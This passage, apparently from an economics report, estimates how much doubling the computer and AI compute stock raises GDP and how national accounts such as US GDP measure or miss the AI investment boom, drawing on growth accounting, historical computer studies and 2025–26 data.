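| Infinite | +1.0% | output × 11 | −1.0% | 91% |

Doubling the stock of computers once would raise GDP by between 0.5 and 1 percent for any elasticity of substitution (σ) from 0.5 to infinity. Estimates for a single doubling are therefore fairly reliable, even though nobody knows σ well.

After ten doublings, the economy has 1,024 times as many computers, and the gain in output depends almost entirely on the elasticity of substitution between computers and other inputs. If the elasticity is 0.5, output has risen by 1 percent and can never rise much further, because the other inputs limit it. If it is infinite, each computer adds as much as the one before, and output is eleven times as large. We can therefore infer very little about the tenth doubling from a small gain in the next one.

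A small gain from doubling the stock of computers does not mean the economy could manage without them. At an elasticity of 0.5, the next doubling adds half a percent to output, but the column for losing computers shows that losing 99 of every 100 would halve it. Banks, hospitals and power grids depend on computers but already have enough for their most important work, so an extra machine goes to something less urgent. The rental price reflects the value of that less urgent use.

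As computers become more plentiful, their share of income rises if σ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, so changes in the share offer some evidence about σ. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that AI compute's share of US GDP rose from 0.13 percent in 2023 to 0.73 percent in 2025, while the amount of compute grew almost tenfold. Taken at face value, these figures give a σ of about 4.

That estimate is probably much too high for the whole economy. The formula assumes that technology stays the same, but companies spent more on AI partly because it could do new things and partly because they expected it to do more later. Bontadini and colleagues also warn that a few leading AI firms account for most of the investment, so an elasticity estimated from totals describes those firms better than it describes their customers.

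### Half a percent next to ordinary growth

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that US business output grew by 2.6 percent in 2025. At that pace, output grows by half a percent in about ten weeks. If AI compute doubled once over a year and then stopped growing, output might grow by 3.1 percent that year instead of 2.6 percent, and growth would return to 2.6 percent the next year.

Growth varies by more than that even without any contribution from computers. TFP grew by 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, a change of 0.7 percentage points between two fairly ordinary years. US statisticians also often revise their first estimate of a quarter's annualized growth by half a point or more, so the effect of a doubling could easily go unnoticed.

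But half a percent of US GDP is still about $150 billion a year, or around $440 per person.

### When the doublings keep coming

AI compute in the United States is doubling about every seven months, so it more than doubles in a year, and its share of income rises during the year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics handles changing shares by averaging each year's share with the previous year's. AI compute's share was about 0.31 percent in 2024 and 0.73 percent in 2025, for an average of 0.52 percent. Physical compute grew by a factor of 3.14, which has a natural logarithm of 1.14. Multiplying this logarithm by the average share gives a contribution of 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2025. The same calculation for 2024 gives 0.25 points.

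A contribution of 0.6 points would be nearly a quarter of the year's growth. That would be unusually large for such a small input, judging by steam power. According to Bontadini and colleagues (2025), steam capital earned about 0.85 percent of GDP between 1830 and 1860, a little more than AI compute earned in the United States in 2025. Steam added 0.29 points a year to productivity growth, including the efficiency gains in making the engines. Steam capital was growing by a little over 10 percent a year, so it took about seven years to double.

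The 0.6-point figure does not depend much on how the 2024 and 2025 shares are averaged. The tripling of compute adds 0.66 points if we use only the 2024 share and 0.5 points if we use only the 2025 share.

Quality-adjusted output grew about 24-fold in 2025. That growth amounts to 7 percentage points of GDP when weighted by the 2024 share, but only 0.7 points when weighted by the 2025 share. The Fisher index, which the US national accounts use, takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors and gives 3.8 points. Korinek and McKelvey give upper bounds of 4 points for 2025 and 2 points for 2024, which would apply only if all the quality improvement passed directly into final output. They say that economists don't yet understand well how AI services turn into final goods.

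Two standard ways of weighting the same data give results that differ tenfold, so the 4-point figure is no guide to what AI contributed in 2025. The 0.6-point figure for physical compute is a better starting estimate, though it leaves out any benefit from algorithms that users did not pay for through chip rents.

### What the 2025 estimate assumes

About half of this compute goes to research and training, if Korinek and McKelvey's even split is right. Compute that serves users produces something useful right away, such as a draft contract, while a training run produces a model that may earn money later or not at all. National accounts treat research spending as investment, so in principle training counts towards GDP at cost, whether or not the model succeeds. If we count only the compute that serves users, the contribution in 2025 falls to about 0.3 points.

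Even that half may earn less than its rental value. Korinek and McKelvey put the rent on American compute for serving users at $110 billion in 2025. They assumed, rather than observed, that AI companies charge customers one and a half times what the compute costs, which gives revenue of $164 billion. Bontadini and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI software and services brought in only about $72 billion worldwide that year, although they stress that their figures are uncertain.

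Some of the gap arises because AI revenue omits part of what the chips produce. Large technology companies use AI chips to rank search results and choose advertisements, which earns money that isn't counted as AI revenue. AI companies also give away much of their service. But part of the spending is for customers that investors hope to win later. Growth accounting assumes that a chip's rent equals what the chip adds now, so to that extent the calculation overstates the present contribution. If the $72 billion had all come from American customers and nothing else counted, the income share would be 0.24 percent and one doubling would add less than 0.2 percent to GDP.

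### Wear, obsolescence and the net gain

GDP is a gross measure, so it includes machines that only replace worn-out or outdated ones. This makes little difference for buildings but more for computers, which lose their value quickly. Oliner found that between 1970 and 1992 computers added even less to net output than to gross output, because depreciation offset so much of the income they generated.

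Of the server's $4,000 rental price, $3,000 covers depreciation and $1,000 is a return to the owner. If AI chips are similar, the country's existing stock loses roughly $155 billion in value each year. Doubling the stock by buying a second set at the same prices would add $150 billion a year to gross output and about $155 billion a year to depreciation. GDP would rise by half a percent, while net output would barely change.

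This result makes sense because firms have already bought chips up to the point where another one only just pays for itself, so they don't want a second full set at the old price. In practice, much of the growth in computing comes from chips that do more per dollar. When the same spending buys twice the computing, replacement costs don't rise, and the whole $150 billion is a net gain.

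## How much did earlier doublings add, and does each add more now?

Robert Solow made his remark about computers and the productivity statistics in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987. American productivity growth had slowed by about one and a half percentage points in the early 1970s. Firms had since spent billions of dollars on computers, yet growth had not recovered. Economists called this the productivity paradox, and several studies concluded that firms earned less from computers than from their other investments.

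In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, Oliner and Sichel (1994) asked how much computers could plausibly have added to output growth. To find computers' income share for the growth-accounting equation, they estimated that a dollar's worth of computers had to earn about 37 cents a year, of which 12 cents was a return to the owner and 24 cents covered the machine's loss of value. A dollar's worth of other equipment and buildings had to earn only 15 cents. But computers earned just 0.6 percent of business income on average between 1970 and 1992, because firms owned so few of them. Even in 1993, they made up only 2 percent of the value of business equipment and buildings.

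Over the 22 years, the stock of computers grew by about 32 percent a year, so it doubled every two and a half years, or nearly nine times in all. It added 0.16 percentage points a year to growth, which comes to about 3.5 percent of output over the period, or 0.4 percent per doubling. Later doublings added more than early ones. Computers' share of income tripled from 0.3 percent in the 1970s to 0.9 percent between 1980 and 1992, and the gain from each doubling rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 percent.

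By this account there was no paradox, because computers could be a good investment for every firm that bought them and still be too small a part of the economy to offset a slowdown of 1.5 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that computers earned the same return as other capital, so Oliner and Sichel repeated it with the most favourable estimates they could find. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had analysed data on 367 firms from a yearly International Data Corporation survey and found that a dollar of computers brought in 81 cents a year, rather than the 37 cents assumed. That return would raise computers' contribution to growth to 0.35 percentage points a year for 1987 to 1991. But the margin of error ran from about 40 to 120 cents, so the true return could have been close to the one assumed.

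Alan Krueger found that people who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 percent more than those who did not. The share of workers using a computer at work rose by 12.8 percentage points between 1984 and 1989. If computers made these additional users 15 percent more productive, output grew by an extra 1.9 percent over the five years, or 0.38 percentage points a year. That is probably too high, since employers may have given computers to people who were already well paid. Even this estimate is only about a quarter of the slowdown.

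The 0.16 points may also be too high, because without computers firms would have spent some of the money on other machines, which would have added to output too. Oliner and Sichel found that in the 1980s the contribution of other capital fell by more than the contribution of computers rose.

### The late 1990s

Oliner and Sichel predicted in 1994 that computers would probably not raise growth much, because their share of the capital stock would stay small. Growth in output per hour then rose from 1.6 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.7 percent in 1996–99. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Oliner and Sichel attributed about two thirds of that increase to information technology.

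| Period | Computers' income share | Doubling time of the stock | Contribution to growth, points a year | Gain in output per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1994 estimates* | | | | |
| 1970–79 | 0.3% | 2.5 years | 0.09 | 0.2% |
| 1980–92 | 0.9% | 2.5 years | 0.21 | 0.5% |
| *2000 estimates* | | | | |
| 1974–90 | 1.0% | 2.2 years | 0.28 | 0.6% |
| 1991–95 | 1.4% | 4.0 years | 0.24 | 1.0% |
| 1996–99 | 1.8% | 1.9 years | 0.62 | 1.2% |

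The last column is the yearly contribution multiplied by the doubling time. The 2000 estimates are higher partly because Oliner and Sichel changed how they measured the stock. In 1994 they used market value, which is low for a computer with one year of service left. In 2000 they used productive capacity, which may have fallen very little for the same computer.

Computers' contribution to growth rose from 0.24 percentage points a year to 0.62 in the late 1990s. About three quarters of that increase came from the stock doubling twice as fast, and a quarter came from each doubling adding more. In the early 1990s the stock took four years to double, so anyone looking for the effect of computers then would have found a smaller one.

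Part of the revival came from making computers rather than using them. Of the 1.05-point increase in productivity growth, 0.46 points came from firms giving their workers more hardware, software and communication equipment. Another 0.26 points came from producing computers and the chips inside them more efficiently. A country that imported all its computers would have missed those 0.26 points, so an estimate of what a larger stock of computers adds should exclude them.

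Other economists got quite different figures for the use of hardware. For 1996–98, Oliner and Sichel estimated 0.58 points a year, while Karl Whelan estimated 0.82. Whelan assumed that old computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them, which makes the stock a third larger. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated 0.36, partly because they counted the services of owner-occupied houses as output, which makes computers a smaller part of the total. They also assumed that new machines take a year to become productive. Their figure of 1.1 percent for computers' share of income implies a gain of about 0.8 percent per doubling, while Whelan's larger stock implies about 1.5 percent.

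Michael Kiley estimated that computers subtracted 0.27 percentage points a year from growth between 1985 and 1998. In his model, installing computers disrupts a firm's normal work, and firms were buying so many that the disruption reduced output by more than the existing machines added. He expected computers to add about half a point a year once the boom ended. Oliner and Sichel objected that the model treats training and support as temporary costs, although mature computer systems also require them.

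Robert Gordon argued that the use of computers had added nothing to the speed-up. After removing the effects of the business cycle, he found an underlying increase of 0.3 points in productivity growth, all of it explained by better methods of making computers. When statisticians revised the national accounts in 1999, his underlying increase rose to 0.5 points, which left 0.2 points for other causes. He was right that a boom temporarily raises productivity growth, and Oliner and Sichel did not try to separate the boom from the trend. But productivity kept growing at roughly the faster pace until about 2004, longer than a cyclical effect would usually last.

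### One-fifth of a doubling

Since a doubling adds about 0.69 times computers' income share, later doublings add more only if that share rises. The share can fall even while the number of computers grows rapidly, if their rental price drops fast enough.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman roughly estimated that doubling the amount of compute has historically brought "maybe one-fifth of a doubling" in the computer industry's revenue. A fifth of a doubling is a factor of 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, so revenue rises by about 15 percent. The industry sells twice as much compute for 1.15 times the money, so the price per unit falls to 1.15 / 2, or about 57 percent of what it was.

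From these figures we can work out the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. For large changes this means dividing the logarithms:

elasticity = ln 2 / −ln 0.574 = 0.693 / 0.555 = 1.25

More generally, if a doubling of compute brings a fraction f of a doubling in revenue, the elasticity is 1 / (1 − f). When f is zero, revenue stays the same however much compute the industry sells, and the elasticity is 1. When f is one, revenue doubles along with compute and the price does not fall.

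A doubling of compute can add much more to GDP than to the computer industry's revenue, however. Suppose computers earn 1 percent of income and a doubling raises their revenue by 15 percent. The industry gains 0.15 percent of GDP, but under the constant-elasticity formula GDP rises by about 0.75 percent. The rest goes to workers and the owners of other capital, who produce more with the cheaper computing. Even if revenue did not rise, GDP would grow by 0.7 percent. Shulman's fraction therefore indicates how fast the gain from a doubling is changing, not the size of that gain. If the fraction is one-fifth, computers' share of income would double after about five doublings of compute, and so would the GDP gain from the next doubling.

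We can partly check Shulman's estimate against Oliner and Sichel's 1994 data. Between 1970 and 1993, American firms' yearly purchases of computers, corrected for quality, doubled about nine times. Spending on them in current dollars doubled about four times, so f was about 0.45, more than twice Shulman's figure. But some of that growth in spending came from the high inflation of those years. Computers' share of all spending on business equipment and buildings rose from 2.6 to 7.6 percent, or one and a half doublings, so each doubling of purchases brought about a sixth of a doubling in share. Shulman's estimate is reasonable if we take it to mean the industry's size relative to the economy.

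He expects f to rise "from one-fifth to one or beyond" as computers become able to do more of the economy's tasks. For f to exceed one, buyers would have to pay more for each unit of compute after the supply had doubled. That requires demand to rise, which can happen if better software makes each chip more useful.

### Does a larger stock earn a larger share?

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, examined the same issue for the whole economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He considered whether information technology could make growth accelerate without limit, and concluded that this depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs.

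*Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post on the paper, describes a typical simulation. The number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income slowly rises, so the 10 percent improvement applies to a growing part of the economy. Growth therefore accelerates even though innovation never speeds up.

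Shulman's one-fifth implies the same elasticity of substitution, 1.25, when computers are a small part of the economy. The match is a coincidence, since Shulman was giving a rough historical figure for one industry. But if his fraction described all capital and stayed constant, growth would eventually accelerate as in Nordhaus's model.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model about which way observable quantities should move. On the best estimates, four of the six moved the opposite way, and he concluded that an economic singularity "is not near". This is good evidence against an acceleration already under way in 2015. It is weaker evidence about AI, because how easily machines can replace workers may change as machines learn new tasks.

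Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks computers have had an elasticity below 1. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer today gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A factor of 100 million is about 27 doublings. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year, or by a factor of about 2.7 over fifty years. Even if transistors had caused all of that growth, each doubling would have added less than 4 percent.

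In the slides for a talk with the same title, Jones charts information technology's share of American value added from 1985 to 2025, on a scale from 3 to 4.5 percent. His explanation is that computers are everywhere but "rapid price declines dominate". According to Recall, a service that produces machine summaries of videos, he reasons that the share fell because the price of computing fell faster than its quantity rose, as one would expect if computers and other inputs mainly complement each other.

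Computers' share of income shows a similar decline, from Oliner and Sichel's 1.8 percent for the late 1990s to roughly 0.7 to 1 percent in the official accounts now, leaving out most AI chips. The methods differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. With AI compute included, the share is about 1.5 percent, and doubling the whole stock adds about 1 percent to output, no more than it did in the late 1990s.

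Jones also asks what would happen if software were suddenly unlimited. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, and he concludes that the economy would be only 2 percent richer. The constant-elasticity formula gives this result when the elasticity is 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.8 the gain would be about 8 percent, and at 1 or above it would have no upper limit. Bontadini and colleagues use a wider measure of software, 6.9 percent of business output, which would also give a larger gain.

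If computers as a whole start with a 1.5 percent share of income, ten doublings would raise output by about 25 percent at an elasticity of 1.25, but by only 1.5 percent at an elasticity of 0.5.

Past movements in computers' share of income may be a poor guide to which of these is right, because they combine two opposing effects. Falling computer prices lower the share, while each new task computers take over raises it. Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), estimate that within individual tasks the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. They think automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones expects AI to be transformative and to keep improving very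 quickly, but has doubts about how much of that improvement will reach total output in the medium term.

### The same calculation for 2025

Korinek and McKelvey's growth rates allow us to recalculate Shulman's fraction for AI. In 2025, American spending on AI compute grew by a factor of 2.42, physical compute by 3.14 and quality-adjusted AI output by 23.7. The fraction is the logarithm of spending growth divided by the logarithm of compute growth:

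physical compute: f = ln 2.42 / ln 3.14 = 0.885 / 1.144 = 0.77

quality-adjusted output: f = ln 2.42 / ln 23.7 = 0.885 / 3.166 = 0.28

| What doubles | Rise in revenue or spending | Unit price afterwards | Implied price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, historically (Shulman) | 15% | 57% | 1.25 |
| Physical AI compute, 2025 | 71% | 86% | 4.4 |
| Quality-adjusted AI output, 2025 | 21% | 61% | 1.4 |

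Shulman was talking about the amount of computation, so physical compute is the closer comparison. A rise from 0.2 to 0.77 looks like the change he predicted. If we also count gains from better algorithms, the fraction is only a little above the old one.

The figure of 0.77 depends heavily on Korinek and McKelvey's assumption that the rental rate of each type of chip stays constant. If buyers had kept the same mix of chips, f would have been exactly one, regardless of how rental rates changed.

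The value of f depends heavily on how fast the price of computing fell. If a dollar had bought 49 percent more computing in 2025 than in 2024, the average yearly gain Epoch AI found in new chips, f would be 0.65. If it had bought twice as much, in line with the more recent trend in new chips, f would be 0.39. For f to be as low as one-fifth, the price would have had to fall by 60 percent in a single year. So the fraction has probably risen for AI chips, but how much is very uncertain.

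A larger fraction does not show that buyers respond more strongly to price. We can estimate an elasticity from prices and quantities alone only if demand stayed the same while supply grew, and demand plainly changed in these years. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that the price of a unit of compute fell by 23 percent in 2025. With Shulman's elasticity of 1.25, buyers would have used 38 percent more compute in response, but they used 214 percent more. Either buyers had become far more sensitive to price, or they wanted 2.3 times as much compute at any given price as they had the year before.

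Growth in demand is the more likely explanation, since AI models had improved and companies were also buying chips ahead of future customers. If demand grew because the models became more useful, that supports Shulman's prediction that the fraction will rise for this reason. If it grew because of investors' hopes, the increase could reverse. The same difficulty affects his historical estimate, because personal computers and the internet also increased demand for computing.

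AI chips are also only part of the computer industry. Some of the money spent on them would otherwise have gone to ordinary servers, so the fraction for all computers must have risen by less than the fraction for AI chips.

The 0.28 for quality-adjusted output has some independent support. In a September 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. With spending growing by a factor of 2.42, a 13-fold fall in price means that the quantity bought grew about 31-fold, which makes f about 0.26. Both figures, however, measure quantity by test performance rather than usefulness to firms.

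### Signs from 2026

Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of the year, up from 0.7 percent before the AI boom. This figure measures spending on new equipment, whereas growth accounting uses the income that existing equipment earns. The two are connected because the equipment that firms buy now has to earn income over the following years.

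Suppose investment stays at 1.4 percent of GDP, the equipment loses 30 percent of its value each year, and its owners require a 10 percent annual return. If the economy grows by 5 percent a year in current dollars, the equipment stock settles at 1.4 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 4 percent of GDP. Its annual rent is 40 percent of that, or 1.6 percent of GDP, and doubling the stock would add about 1.1 percent to output. At the earlier rate of investment, the stock, its rent and the gain from doubling would all be half as large. These estimates hold only if the equipment earns what its owners require. Investment could double on expectations alone, and then the extra output would not follow.

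Compute prices may be starting to rise, which could settle part of the question. Korinek and McKelvey compare AI with semiconductors, whose output grew enormously for decades while their share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable, because each generation of chips was so much cheaper than the one before. They think this pattern may now weaken, and mention rising compute prices and firms' rapidly growing use of AI tools such as Claude Code, a programming assistant, but they give no figures for the price rise. If the rise is real and lasts while the supply of compute keeps growing, f would be above one, and only growing demand could explain it. A temporary shortage of chips or electricity could also raise prices, so a few months of higher rents would not be enough evidence.

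There is also some evidence that AI is taking over a wider range of work. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, run by Epoch AI with the polling company Ipsos and published in August 2026, one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a colleague or contractor. The result fits Shulman's argument that computing earns more as it does more kinds of task. But the survey does not measure how much work has moved to AI, because someone who hands over one small job a month would count the same as someone who hands over half their work.

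Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so little of this demand can be traced directly to the best-known AI companies. Rapid growth in what their customers pay would therefore show that a minority of the chips had become more valuable. The value of the rest depends on how much another chip adds to services such as search and advertising.

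## What do national accounts record of the computing boom, and what do they miss?

Statisticians calculate GDP mainly by adding up spending on final goods and services, then adding exports and subtracting imports. They subtract imports because the spending total already includes them. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives an example in The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. If a shop imports a sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, GDP rises by roughly the $500 the shop added.

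Buying an imported AI server hardly changes GDP, because national accounts subtract it as an import and add it as investment, or as inventory while it sits in a warehouse. People often misread the import entry as a loss. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and describes AI investment as holding growth back. If nobody had bought the equipment, both entries would be missing and GDP would be about the same.

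### How much the investment boom adds

Published estimates of what AI investment adds to growth differ mostly because some economists subtract imports and others don't. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate of 0.97 percentage points in the first three quarters of 2025, before subtracting imports. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, three Bank of Italy economists calculate that technology investment added more than 1 point in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports. Their net figures for the next two quarters are 0.6 and 0.2 points. Joseph Briggs and his colleagues at Goldman Sachs called the effect of AI investment on growth in 2025 "basically zero", The Spokesman-Review reports.

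Three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), got a higher figure for early 2026 in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. The Turkish news site Harici reports it as about 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1 percent growth. Two of the economists' choices raise the figure. They count all software and power equipment, much of which has nothing to do with AI, and they subtract only part of computer imports, because some go to consumers.

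Economists have to make such choices because the accounts have no entry for AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles US GDP. Three of its statisticians, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), explain in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the bureau's tables distinguish three kinds of blade for powered circular saws but have no product category for AI alone.

Statisticians may also be missing part of the investment. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that GDP in mid-2025 would have been about 0.4 percent higher if the official data had included all spending by the five biggest data-centre builders. This estimate is right only if the import data included the equipment missing from the investment figures. If the equipment is missing from both, the omissions cancel out and GDP is unaffected.

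Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added $160 billion to US activity since 2022, of which official figures included only $45 billion. Goldman attributed the gap to the BEA's treatment of semiconductors as intermediate inputs, which are goods used up in making other products. That can't explain the gap by itself, because a server counts as investment and its price includes the chips inside it.

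### Profits that appear in no country's GDP

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that the usual way of subtracting imports removes too much from US GDP. American investment in computing equipment has nearly tripled since 2023, to about $400 billion a year, and net imports of such equipment have risen almost dollar for dollar. But much of the value of those imports comes from American chip designers.

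Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, pays contractors such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them, and sells them to companies abroad that build servers and sell those to American data centres. In Epoch's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and the data centre pays $50,000 for it as part of a server. Foreign firms add $20,000 of value and Nvidia adds $30,000.

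| | Correct entry | Actual entry |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the US data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's contribution) | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

Nvidia's $30,000 margin isn't counted as a goods export because American figures for goods exports come from customs records, and the chip was already abroad when Nvidia sold it. It isn't counted as an export of intellectual property either, since TSMC pays nothing for the designs. Another category covers goods that American firms buy and resell abroad, but only if the goods are unchanged, and Nvidia's chips are packaged and tested before resale. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave out the margin too, so no country's GDP includes it.

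Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't cause this problem. When Apple sells an iPhone in the United States, it adds its margin after the phone enters the country, so only the contractor's price counts as an import.

The BEA has no data on Nvidia's foreign sales of this kind, so Epoch used the company's profits as a substitute. It multiplied Nvidia's worldwide operating income, excluding one-off charges for its H20 chip, by the share of profit that Nvidia books in the United States. For the current financial year, it assumed the same share as the year before. The missing amount averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025, and including it would raise GDP growth over the past year by about 0.3 percentage points.

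The error in measured growth depends on how fast the missing amount rises. In a $31 trillion economy, a 0.3-point shortfall in growth means that Nvidia's uncounted yearly income grew by a little over $90 billion. If its profits levelled off, GDP would still be too low but its growth rate would be right. Epoch projects a gap of almost 2 points a year by the end of 2028, but only if Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially.

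Nvidia's profits are a rough proxy for the missing value. Some chips may enter the United States at cost, in which case the import figure never included Nvidia's margin and needs no correction. But operating income also leaves out part of the missing value, namely what Nvidia pays its American staff to coordinate production and shipping.

The estimate is hard to check against other official figures. Nvidia's profits do appear in gross domestic income, which measures the same production as GDP by adding up wages, profits and taxes. So, all else equal, gross domestic income should be higher than GDP, but in the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.9 percent lower. It also has its own errors, partly because it can miss income that people hide from the tax authorities.

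According to Epoch, the BEA confirmed its analysis and explained that US customs documents don't cover goods that never cross the US border. International guidelines already called for counting such sales as exports when the BEA considered doing so in 2014, and new guidelines from 2025 are clearer on this point. The bureau made no change, partly because it lacked data and partly because critics objected that counting goods made overseas as American exports would interfere with efforts to promote manufacturing at home. Epoch thinks earlier analysts overlooked the problem, but *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* had already warned in January 2026 that official statistics might miss some of the value American firms add to hardware produced abroad.

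Israel does adjust its national accounts for goods that subcontractors or related companies make and sell abroad, as Nitzan Shechter, who is responsible for those accounts at the Central Bureau of Statistics, explains in JNS's *What Nvidia's $21 billion networking quarter reveals about Israel's economy*. Globes' *הכלכלה הישראלית שוב מהמרת על ענקית טכנולוגיה אחת* reports that Israel's economy grew by 3.5 percent in 2025 with this production and 2.1 percent without it. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Israeli networking business. The economist Benjamin Bental objects that such output has nothing to do with employment in Israel or the productivity of Israeli workers, though he accepts the logic of counting it as a return on Israeli know-how.

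His objection is also relevant to the claim about doubling computers. The income Epoch found comes from designing chips, and a country that only uses them earns none of it. Adding that income to US GDP would correct an error, but it wouldn't mean the machines are any more useful to the firms that run them.

### Computing as an input, and computing for free

Once a server is running, its effect on GDP depends on who buys its services. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* classifies a personal ChatGPT subscription as consumption, a foreign firm's use of an American data centre as an export, and training a new model on rented chips as investment in research. All of these add to GDP directly. But when a company buys the same subscription for its staff, the subscription is an intermediate input. Statisticians leave it out of final spending to avoid counting it twice, since it is already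 part of the value of what the company sells.

Suppose an accounting firm earns $1 million a year from preparing households' tax returns, and starts spending $20,000 of that on AI. GDP still includes $1 million of tax returns, but $20,000 of it now comes from the AI company and $980,000 from the accounting firm. GDP rises only if the firm prepares more or better returns, or if staff it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

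In principle, the national accounts lose nothing by treating AI as an input, but in practice they can miss a gain from AI when a firm cuts its prices. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If an accounting firm charges 10 percent less for the same number of tax returns and the price index misses the cut, the national accounts will show a 10 percent fall in output even though output hasn't changed.

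Economists have looked for these gains indirectly. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) reports that AI raises productivity and saves inputs in its baseline model. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity seemed to grow faster in the more exposed industries, but each group's trend had stayed fairly steady over time, which suggests that AI isn't yet the cause.

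GDP leaves out the free use of AI services by design. If an AI company spends a cent on rented computing to answer a free user's question, the data centre has produced a cent's worth of output, but the AI company has used up a cent's worth of inputs and sold nothing. These cancel out, so the answer adds nothing to GDP. Funding the answer with advertising makes little difference, because the advertiser's payment is also an intermediate input.

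Korinek and McKelvey think consumers probably get much more value from AI than companies earn from it, as with many digital services, but GDP was never meant to include that extra value.

### Correcting prices for quality

To convert spending into real output, statisticians need a price index that adjusts for improvements in quality. Suppose a manufacturer sells a server for $10,000 this year, and next year sells one that does 1.5 times as much computing for the same price. The price of a given amount of computing has fallen by a third, so the same spending counts as 50 percent more real output.

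Statisticians usually use hedonic adjustment to compare the prices of fast-changing products. They treat a computer as a bundle of characteristics, such as speed and memory, estimate what buyers pay for each one, and use the estimates to compare the prices of different models. Conversable Economist notes that the US consumer price index for computers fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018. Few buyers paid three quarters less, because hardly anyone in 2018 wanted a computer with 2005 capabilities.

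A price index can miss much of the improvement in computers. If statisticians compare only models that are on sale in both years, and a manufacturer keeps its old model's price unchanged while selling a much better one at the same price, the index won't fall. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 2018 paper by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, who found that official indexes had substantially understated the fall in semiconductor prices, even though it was well known that chips were improving quickly. New products cause errors too. In 1999 Hausman estimated that the consumer price index for telecommunications had overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones.

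Agencies do correct such errors, though slowly. *America's Economy Was Bigger Than We Thought* (Politano, 2023) reports that the BEA began adjusting cloud-computing prices for quality in its 2023 revision of GDP. Highfill and colleagues say the choice of prices could still substantially affect measured growth, especially in chip and server manufacturing.

But the effect on GDP would be much smaller than the effect on the chip industry's output. If imported chips were twice as good as the accounts assume, real investment would be higher, but so would real imports, and the two corrections would roughly cancel. The corrections would also roughly cancel when an American computer maker buys American chips, because the chip maker would have produced more but the computer maker would have used more inputs for the same output. GDP rises only to the extent that American producers sell the better chips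 abroad or to final buyers.

### AI as an island

Korinek and McKelvey argue that AI barely shows up in GDP mainly because its prices are falling. Spending on AI, and so its weight in GDP, therefore grows far more slowly than its output. They compare AI to a country whose exports grow enormously while the price of each unit collapses, a case the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called "immiserizing growth". Official price indexes also don't reflect improvement this fast. Korinek and McKelvey's price index for AI services falls by 94 percent a year, while even a fall of 20 to 30 percent is exceptional in official statistics.

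The upper bounds for the missing GDP growth, 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 points in 2025, rest on the assumption that every improvement in AI services passes directly into what firms produce with them. After a 94 percent fall in price, an accounting firm can buy about sixteen times as much AI for the same money, so the assumption holds only if AI's contribution to the firm's tax returns also becomes sixteen times as large. But a household needs only one tax return, and checking it sixteen times is not worth sixteen times as much as checking it once. Conversable Economist makes a similar point about speed and power, which may be worth a lot to users up to some level and much less beyond it.

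The true figure for 2025 is therefore probably far below 4 points. Korinek and McKelvey say they aren't claiming that errors in measuring AI are large enough today to change headline figures materially.

They also propose separate accounts for AI, which treat all the data centres and AI laboratories as if they were on an island. The island imports electricity and human labour, exports AI services to the human economy, and invests by training new models. Its "AI GDP" is its exports plus its investment, minus its imports. Chips cancel out because they count as both investment and imports.

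| $ billion | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (investment in models) | 18 | 110 |
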